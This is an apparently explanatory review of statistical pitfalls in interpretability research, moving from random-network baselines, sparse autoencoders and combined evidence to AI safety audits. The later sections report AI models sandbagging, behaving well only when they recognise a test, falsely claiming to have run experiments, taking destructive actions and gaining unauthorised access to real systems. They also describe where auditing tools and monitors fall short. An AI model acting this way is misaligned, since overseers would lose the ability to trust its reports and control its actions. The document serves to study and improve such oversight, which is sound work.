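In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. A scan measures many places at once, and the analyses hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons.

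Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many networks with the same architecture and random weights, and calculate a p-value with the formula given above, using the random networks as controls. They tried this with 20 random networks per task:

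- **Sentiment:** probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks.
- **Parts of speech:** only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the majority guess.
- **Locations of places:** the final layers of Pythia-160M beat versions that kept its word embeddings but had random weights in the other layers.

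The sentiment result is a null result, so it needs the same scrutiny. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained layer had to beat all 20 to be significant at the 0.05 level. BERT's advantage over the random networks also grew in later layers. The test may therefore have had too little power to detect what BERT had learned. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would have required at least 239 random networks.

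The comparison with the salmon is also inexact. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so its results were flukes. A random network does pass on information about the words in its input, and words such as "terrible" predict sentiment. The probe's success may therefore be real, in which case correcting for multiple comparisons wouldn't remove it. Comparing a trained model with random networks shows whether training made the information easier to read. The trained model may still use information that a random network would also pass on, so the comparison can't rule that out.

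Méloux and colleagues call their test a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence, as when two redundant pathways can each produce a behaviour. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which causal questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, and report how uncertain it is.

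### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and, as a baseline, on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of what activated the feature, then used it to judge which of the marked words in new examples activated it. The score was an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

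Trained and random networks scored similarly, and both scored far above a control that gave a word a new random embedding each time it occurred. Sixteen randomly chosen features from the largest trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, while four features from the control's early layers scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

A random network can score well because it still gives each word a consistent vector. For example, one feature in an untrained network responded to the word "papers", so it was easy to explain. Heap and colleagues could tell the trained and random networks apart by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They conclude that a high average score isn't evidence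 of learned computation, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the language model trained and restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values, or close to them:

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Restricted autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
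| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing of behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the restricted versions was less random than it sounds, because it left considerable room for learning. It let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with another that was originally at right angles to it.

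Their test on artificial data avoids this objection because they built the activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

### Checking results as they come in

Researchers often monitor an experiment and stop when the answer looks clear, which also produces false positives. If there is no effect and a researcher runs an ordinary 5% test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one test is significant is about 19%.

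The method in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, allows for this. It estimates the average score of an intervention, such as the share of a behaviour that a patch restores. An ordinary 95% interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing it at every sample size at once, so a researcher can check as often as desired and stop at any time. In the simplest version, the estimate's margin of error after n trials is

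fixed sample size: √[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

every sample size: √[ln(2/δₙ) / 2n], where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

Here δ is the allowed chance of error, such as 0.05. The values of δₙ add up to δ, so the chance that any interval in the sequence misses the true average is at most δ. At 2,000 trials, this guarantee widens the margin of error from 0.030 to 0.070.

A statistical test that accounts for how much the scores vary needs fewer trials than a simpler test that ignores this variation. On GPT-2 small's name-completion task, patching in a 13-head circuit restored 97.2% of the behaviour on average. The more efficient test needed 102 trials to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while the simpler test needed 1,875.

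The guarantee holds only if every score lies between 0 and 1 and the researcher draws inputs independently from a stated population. The researcher must also specify in advance what to estimate and how to choose the interventions. The researcher may test likely failures more often as the experiment goes on if the analysis gives those trials less weight to compensate. When searching over K components, the researcher must divide δ by K.

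The choice of interventions can greatly change the result. In one experiment, a researcher reduced a layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256, then tested whether the two networks still agreed after some unit values were swapped between images. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

Forcing scores into the required range can also create an apparent effect where there is none. The patching score counts any negative value as 0. If a patch raises the score by 0.1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest, its true average effect is zero, but the average after this adjustment is 0.05. With enough trials, the method would correctly certify that the adjusted average is above zero. Rescaling the scores so that negative values fit within the range would avoid the problem.

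## Do several kinds of evidence together settle the question?

Researchers often use several experiments to support the claim that a model relies on a property. They might decode the property, delete the direction that encodes it, and steer with the same direction. Positive results from all three may be wrong for the same reason, so together they may not be much stronger evidence than one.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

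Let E₁ and E₂ be two results and R the hypothesis that the model relies on the thing under test. Their combined likelihood ratio is

P(E₁, E₂ | R) / P(E₁, E₂ | not R) = [P(E₁ | R) / P(E₁ | not R)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, R) / P(E₂ | E₁, not R)]

The last factor is the ordinary likelihood ratio for E₂ if the two results are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that once we know whether the model relies on the thing, learning E₁ doesn't change the probability of E₂. In the earlier invented examples, positive probe and ablation results had likelihood ratios of 1.58 and 12. If they were conditionally independent, two positives would have a combined ratio of about 19 and raise belief from 0.50 to 0.95.

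A probe and an ablation of the probe's direction are rarely independent. In the earlier example of tweets, the probe for gender found a direction that also contained sentiment, so deleting it damaged a classifier that never used gender, and the same mistake made both tests positive. Suppose all of the ablation's false positives arise this way, so the probe succeeds in each of them. Both tests then come out positive in 5% of cases where the model doesn't rely on the feature, rather than 3%, and the combined ratio is 0.57/0.05 = 11.4. The ablation alone had a ratio of 12, so the successful probe adds no evidence of reliance.

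Stronger tests have more to lose. Suppose two tests each detect reliance 80% of the time, independently, and each have a false-positive rate of 10%, but some false positives come from a fault that affects both:

| Share of each test's false positives due to the common fault | Both positive without reliance | Combined ratio | Belief moves from 0.05 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 64 | 0.77 |
| Half | 5.3% | 12 | 0.39 |
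| All | 10% | 6.4 | 0.25 |

Dependence between results can also make their combined evidence stronger than the product of their likelihood ratios. In the two-copy toy network, a null result from ablating a copy and a null result from steering it each have a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Multiplying these ratios would lower the probability of reliance from 60% to 14%. The correct probability is zero, because ablation misses reliance only in the OR network and steering misses it only in the AND network, so a network that relies on the copies can't produce both nulls. Researchers therefore learn most from combining experiments that miss reliance in different circumstances.

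### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a case where several results agreed but were still misleading. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. They picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Steering those heads with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random sets of heads, and the random sets did much worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

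But the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. A head on which the probe does badly will probably also give a noisy vector, so the random heads may have failed because their vectors were poor. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads. With trained edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as an edit with access to every head. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were just as effective, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

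Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone can't show where a behaviour is located. This seems right for trained edits, because if the search succeeds at many randomly chosen places, success at a particular place has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The experiment doesn't show that the 16 original heads are unimportant, because nobody ablated them.

Checking methods against each other can also be circular. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) note in *LACUNA* that comparing two methods for locating stored knowledge measures only whether they agree. Both could be wrong, so researchers need cases where they already know the location.

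### Quirke's stress test

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads for four properties:

- Necessity: ablating the head damages one type of problem more than others.
- Decodability: a linear probe can read the type of problem or the requested operation from the head's output.
- Same-prompt repair: putting the head's original output back after the ablation repairs the damage.
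- Cross-prompt transfer: moving the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model perform the first operation.

Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 25 prompts for each of five types of problem (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times) and for a control set of facts. The ablation screen covered all 18 combinations of model and prompt set and found a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of them. Probes on the selected heads' combined outputs identified the type of problem with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93. The full transfer test, with its controls, covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations that involved computation.

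Qwen's time arithmetic seemed a promising case. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on these problems and by at most 0.486 nats on any other type. Restoring the output of the most important head, which is in the first layer, repaired 82% of the damage when done at the prompt's positions, but only 6% when done at the answer's positions.

Quirke then moved this head's output from a prompt that asked the model to add hours into one that asked it to subtract them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. In the control, where both prompts asked for the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. Wrong answers and answers in impossible formats also became more likely. The head had therefore carried over something general about the source prompt rather than addition specifically.

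No other head that Quirke tested transferred an operation cleanly:

| Model and problem | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209, but more in the control |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
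| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Same-prompt repair adds little to the evidence from ablation that a model relies on a head. Restoring the head's output at every position undoes the ablation, so full repair is certain. The experiment does help show when the model needs the head, during the prompt or during the answer.

### Why the negative result is bounded

Quirke ran two positive controls to test whether the transfer method could have succeeded. In one, Quirke took an average direction for a task from worked examples and added it to Qwen's activations on prompts that didn't specify the task. Success rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same direction had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite.

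The other control used a small transformer trained to add and subtract modulo 10. In one of three training runs, the network developed a compact signal for the operation. Changing that signal overrode the instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs didn't develop such a signal, so they provided no test of the method.

The main experiment moved an attention head's output against an explicit instruction in a full-sized model, and neither control did the same. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that no portable signal exists. The word "before" also remains in the subtraction prompt, where every other head can read it, so the other heads could easily outweigh the one that was replaced. The failure to transfer counts against the claim that a single head carries a portable operation, but it is very weak evidence that the model doesn't rely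 on that head. The results for heads also lack complete confidence intervals.

In a related experiment on expressions such as (a + b) × c, Quirke found a direction in Qwen's residual stream that clearly encoded whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Adding the direction for the other operation produced that operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials, both from addition to subtraction and the reverse. The 95% interval has an upper limit of 10.9%, well below the 30% that Quirke had set in advance as a reference. The result was the same for (a + b) + c. In the multiplication version, steering one of the two ways barely changed the output, so that null result is weaker evidence. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed before the edit took place, so it is not evidence either way.

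### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

An older conflict between methods concerns how models recall facts. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. A method called ROME rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one feed-forward block, which its developers chose using causal tracing.

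Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing with editing on 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They expected edits to work best in layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

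ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This can't fully explain why tracing predicted so little, because other editing methods varied more and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing finds where the model carries a fact, and an edit in a different layer can override that fact.

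Later work mostly supports this. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that nearly all of 160 places in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model could take on new facts when trained separately. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing and editing pointed to the same region, the early and middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. This is not a contradiction, because two methods can agree on the best region on average without agreeing on where each fact is.

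Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, controlled where two models stored new facts. They taught the models facts about fictitious authors while updating only a random 10% of the vectors that feed-forward neurons add to the residual stream. They then tried to make the models forget these facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Changing the same vectors never worked significantly better in 16 comparisons (all p-values were above 0.3). With five runs per condition, this doesn't show that the two choices work equally well, but the differences were small and went in both directions.

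Location seems to matter more in tests of whether forgotten information comes back. Boglioni and colleagues confined the personal details of invented people to known weights. After further training designed to recover those details, the model leaked the fewest email addresses when unlearning had been restricted to those weights. But the best unrestricted method protected phone and driver's licence numbers equally well. The restricted method also used a different training objective, so location may not explain all of its advantage.

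In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing which layers of a model to edit to change its facts about which sport an athlete plays. After they edited the layers where probes could first read the sport, retraining on half of the original facts recovered about 20% of the others, compared with up to 63% when causal tracing chose the layers. They argue that tracing tends to pick components that turn a fact into an answer, so editing those components leaves the fact in place. Localisation can therefore still be useful despite Hase and colleagues' result, but a method that locates one step of a computation may be poor at locating another.

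### Decodable but inert

Probes could decode the inner operation in Quirke's composed expressions, but steering along the direction they found didn't change the operation. The model may never use that direction, may have finished using it before the layer where steering was applied, or may keep other copies of the information. The probe may also have found only part of the signal.

A researcher could separate these explanations by swapping activations between two prompts that differ only in the operation. As a positive control, the researcher can first swap the whole residual stream at one layer, which must produce the other prompt's first answer token because later layers receive no other input. The researcher can then narrow the swap to particular positions and finally to the direction. If swapping a position changes the answer but swapping only the direction doesn't, the direction is incomplete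 or irrelevant. If swapping a position changes the answer only in earlier layers, the model has already used that position's information by the later layers. If swapping several positions changes the answer only when they are swapped together, the information is spread across them.

### Influential but not decodable

Wang and Veitch found five heads that strongly influenced truthfulness but did not have high probe accuracy, and the counting transformer described earlier showed a similar mismatch. The probe may be too simple to detect the relevant information, or the activation may contain only part of it. The head may also carry no information about truth, and the trained edit may simply have added something to the residual stream through it.

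Copying the head's ordinary output between runs with true and false answers would help show whether the head normally carries information relevant to the answer. If the copied output changes the answer, the head does carry such information, and more flexible probes may find it. If only the trained edit changes the answer, the edit probably added something that the head doesn't normally write.

### Steerable but not needed

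Sometimes steering a component changes behaviour but ablating it doesn't. Either a spare copy compensated for the ablation, or the steering worked through a route the model doesn't normally use. The random heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment may be an example of the second case, although ablations would be needed to confirm that the behaviour persists without them.

The joint ablations described earlier can help tell the difference. If ablating the component does extra damage once its likely substitutes are disabled, the component is probably a spare copy or an idle backup. If ablating it does no extra damage even after a thorough search for substitutes, the unusual route becomes more likely.

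### Needed but not steerable

Qwen's time-arithmetic head was necessary but didn't transfer the operation. It might perform a general function that both operations need, or carry the operation together with other heads. Quirke's method might also have failed to override the instruction.

Quirke ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero. A narrower ablation would replace a head's output with its average over two prompts that contain the same times, one for addition and one for subtraction. This removes most of what distinguishes the operations and keeps what they have in common. If the ablation does little damage, the head probably matters because of work that both operations share. If it does a lot of damage, the next step is to transfer the outputs of several heads together, because this may work even when transferring each one alone fails, as with the two copies in an AND network.

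### Assumptions that papers leave out

Such conflicts are hard to resolve when researchers don't state what their experiments assume. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want papers to follow a norm from economics and list their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the data to support a causal conclusion. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu also want papers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

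One coder examined ten interpretability papers and found no section devoted to identification assumptions, though six papers discussed them in part. Five papers treated a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as causal support without separating it from those assumptions. In an audit of 30 papers, two coders also found no such section. They counted 19 or 26 cases of treating a measure of success as causal support in this way, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

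The larger audit is weak evidence. Its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't have known whether the main text had such a section. They also agreed poorly about disclosure (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The smaller audit records no test that could have falsified the claims in Wang, Variengien and colleagues' study of name completion, but that study's greedy search for gaps in its circuit was such a test. A paper can test an assumption without giving the test a separate heading.

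The proposal to list assumptions is still useful, especially for combining evidence. If a probe and an ablation both assume that a direction contains only grammatical number, the list would show readers that one false assumption could undermine both results.

### Is success on a practical task enough?

Some researchers think the field should worry less about explaining mechanisms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, citing self-repair among other obstacles. The team now judges methods by how well they do on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal.

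The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The team note that the vector was useful even though the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

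Proxy tasks have also exposed failures that other measures missed. One team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without learning whether this made them more useful. When the team tried autoencoders on practical problems, probes built from them mostly didn't generalise better to new kinds of data, although the team had predicted they would.

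This is a good argument about how to choose methods. If the claim is only that a vector changes a score, the changed score can establish it. Lin and Liu accept this, since their proposal applies only to papers that make causal claims about mechanisms. But the 8% figure matters because it seems to show how the model would behave if it didn't think it was being tested. Steering might instead have caused some of the misbehaviour by disrupting something else. The Google DeepMind team themselves call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

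They also warn that people can optimise a proxy until it no longer tracks the goal. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the team don't explain how researchers would notice when this happens. The team's advice to test on different data helps, but researchers have to know which differences matter. For a lie detector, that depends partly on whether it detects something the model relies on when it lies or only something that accompanied lies in the benchmark.

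## What can a safety audit conclude when interpretability tools find nothing?

AI developers test new models for deception, hidden goals and other behaviour they might miss in ordinary use. They publish many of the results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so some audits also use interpretability tools to examine its activations. Auditors can investigate any signs of deception the tools find. If the tools find nothing, the developer may cite the result as reassurance, but its value depends on how often the tools miss deception when it is present.

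### Readings of activations in system cards

Anthropic's system cards regularly cover evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. For an April 2026 card, Anthropic measured awareness that the model had not stated and inhibited its internal representations of that awareness. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive.

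Inhibiting a representation is a stronger test than reading it. In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness made the model misbehave more often. If the subtraction had not changed the model's behaviour, the model might still have been behaving well because it recognised the test. The subtraction could have left some of the awareness in place, or later layers could have restored it.

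Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a search for internal states that the model did not express. The search used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes the activation at one token in ordinary language. A version of Claude read transcripts with this tool and looked for places where the descriptions differed from or went beyond what Mythos had written. People then reviewed the findings.

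In one chat, Mythos rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that the second of its two strategies had won decisively in its runs, although it had no tools for running code. The NLA's descriptions at the words of that claim included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

The transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The NLA reading is evidence that the activations contained this information as Mythos wrote the claim, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. But an NLA only decodes activations, so the reading can't show whether the information affected what Mythos wrote. Anthropic also doesn't report a matched control, such as a session in which the model really had run the game. If the NLA sometimes described honest reports as invented, this reading would be much weaker evidence.

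Anthropic applied the interpretability tool to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had flagged, using activations from an early snapshot of the model. It concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated significant misalignment concerns. Flagged transcripts should contain more misbehaviour than average, so this result is evidence about the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitoring can detect. The sample probably didn't include deception that looked like normal work.

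The same card reports a null result that is easier to quantify, from an audit that read only transcripts and not activations. Anthropic looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, in 500 transcripts from chemical and biological evaluations and 300 from cybersecurity evaluations. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. The method used earlier for 60 prompts without a flip gives upper limits on how common sandbagging could be, but they depend on how much of it the grader would recognise:

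| Share of sandbagging that the grader would recognise | Upper limit, chemical and biological | Upper limit, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Half | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| A tenth | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| None | No limit | No limit |

Reading more transcripts would lower the limits in the first three rows but wouldn't show which row applies. If a model convincingly imitated a weaker one, a grader would see little sign of it.

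### Evaluation awareness in the newest model

In the corresponding investigation of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critical LessWrong post by cheema (2026), gives these figures. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the readings showed no awareness, and 2 to 5 means that the evidence was weak or that the awareness had no connection to anything the model did, so the other 57% of transcripts are not all free of evaluation awareness.

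A score of 6 or higher means that the readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice. The judge bases this score on readings, and nobody changes the awareness to see whether the choice changes too, so the score isn't a causal finding. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of evaluation awareness's effect on behaviour. The direction isn't obvious, because in Mythos 5.1 Anthropic found cases where the model apparently recognised a test and behaved well, and others where it apparently considered the environment fake and took an unauthorised action.

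### Do the tools help to predict behaviour?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested whether reading activations helps to predict the effect of changing a prompt. Its automated pipeline samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and checks them for unexpected behaviour. An investigator model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

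Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to a and b reduced this to 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

The researchers turned these experiments into questions about whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that the answer was yes. In some trials it could also query the activations up to five times, using an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

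None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

The tools' outputs changed the predictor's answers, so it wasn't ignoring them. In the randomNum example, the NLA's description helped it identify the parameter names as the cause. But other outputs missed the relevant information or were misleading, which cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the transcript typically did too. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA explicitly stated the causal connection only 0.6% of the time.

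A reading can therefore be accurate and still add almost nothing. In the earlier formula for combining evidence, the transcript is the first result and the reading is the second, and the reading's likelihood ratio may be close to 1 once the predictor has the transcript. The study doesn't show this for steering or patching, which the researchers excluded because an intervention could come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast.

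Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude that the tools are useless. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, while the investigations in system cards cover behaviours such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations. Auditors also tend to follow up unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than average ones. And many claims in system cards are about what a model believed, not what would happen if the prompt were different.

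They also point out the limits of this defence. A claim about belief often implies a causal claim. For example, the claim that a model considered a permissions bypass legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have gone ahead had it considered the bypass illegitimate. The tools' failure on simple behaviours also gives little reason to expect success on harder ones. Most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who only read the transcript, so it is generally unclear how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that their results neither validate nor invalidate the use of these tools in audits, and that causal claims based on the tools are only "suggestive evidence". This seems a fair reading of a null result on a related but different task.

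### Planting something to find

To estimate how often an audit misses a hidden goal, researchers train models to have hidden goals and ask auditors to find the goals. These models are positive controls for the audit because they are known to have a hidden goal.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated a model from an auditing exercise so that others could test their methods on it. The original model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated it discovered this objective. With so few teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams investigated the same model, so the result is also limited evidence of how well they would do on others.

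AuditBench, a larger test from Anthropic, has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An automated investigator tried to identify the behaviours using 13 different sets of tools. The most effective tools used another model to generate varied prompts for the target, without reading activations. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier targets. Some tools produced accurate evidence when tested alone but didn't help the investigator. It used them too little, couldn't separate the signal from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct hypothesis.

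If an interpretability tool mostly finds easier targets that other methods would also find, a negative result from it adds little to a safety audit in which those methods have also found nothing.

In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes testing ten ways of detecting sandbagging planted in models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that prompting the models to do their best was unreliable, but training them on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A lack of improvement is stronger evidence that a model wasn't sandbagging, at least if it would have hidden its abilities in the same way as the models with planted sandbagging.

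### From planted goals to natural ones

The results carry over to ordinary models only if their hidden goals would be about as easy to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit detects 80% of planted goals, gives a false alarm for 10% of models without one, and comes back clean for a model that had a 5% chance of having a hidden goal:

| Detection rate for natural goals | Likelihood ratio of a clean audit | Probability of a hidden goal afterwards |
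|---|---|---|
| 80%, as for planted goals | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 0.89 | 4.5% |
| 10%, no better than the false-alarm rate | 1 | 5% |

Experiments with planted goals can't show which row is right. Researchers usually plant a goal with a short period of narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces in the activations. They may also train the model to hide the goal, which could make it harder to find than a natural one. A detector that works on one kind of case can fail on another, as the truth probes trained only on honest answers did. Karvonen and colleagues chose three tools because those tools had helped auditors with planted behaviours, but they didn't help with natural ones. The tasks also differed, so this result is a reason for caution in applying findings from planted behaviours to natural ones, but it doesn't cleanly measure the difference between them.

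Natural failures are rarer, but they provide a more direct test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The fourth was in a set of transcripts, also from runs with internet access, that the company had overlooked, so even a perfect detector would have missed it.

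Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reviewed 9.2 million of them with Claude. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The known incidents served as a positive control, but because there were only four, finding them all is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. Anthropic had also already recognised these incidents, so they may be easier to find than any that remain.

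### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's case for safety relies on more than interpretability tools finding nothing. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. It separately argues that the models have limited ability to act covertly and that safeguards might prevent harm if they were misaligned. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. In the September system card, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm low, having previously called it very low, and attributed the change to uncertainty after the cybersecurity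 incidents.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its feedback.

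Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

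A reader can accept the low risk estimate and still doubt the methods. A model that couldn't cause a catastrophe would pose little risk whether or not it had a hidden goal, so evidence about its capabilities can support a low estimate even if the search for hidden goals had little chance of finding one. In that case, the claim that the models have no dangerous goals would have passed with what Mayo calls low severity, because the audit might well have come back clean even if the claim were false. The argument from limited capabilities also weakens as models become more capable. To rely on clean audits instead, a developer would need evidence of how often they miss goals like the ones it is worried about.
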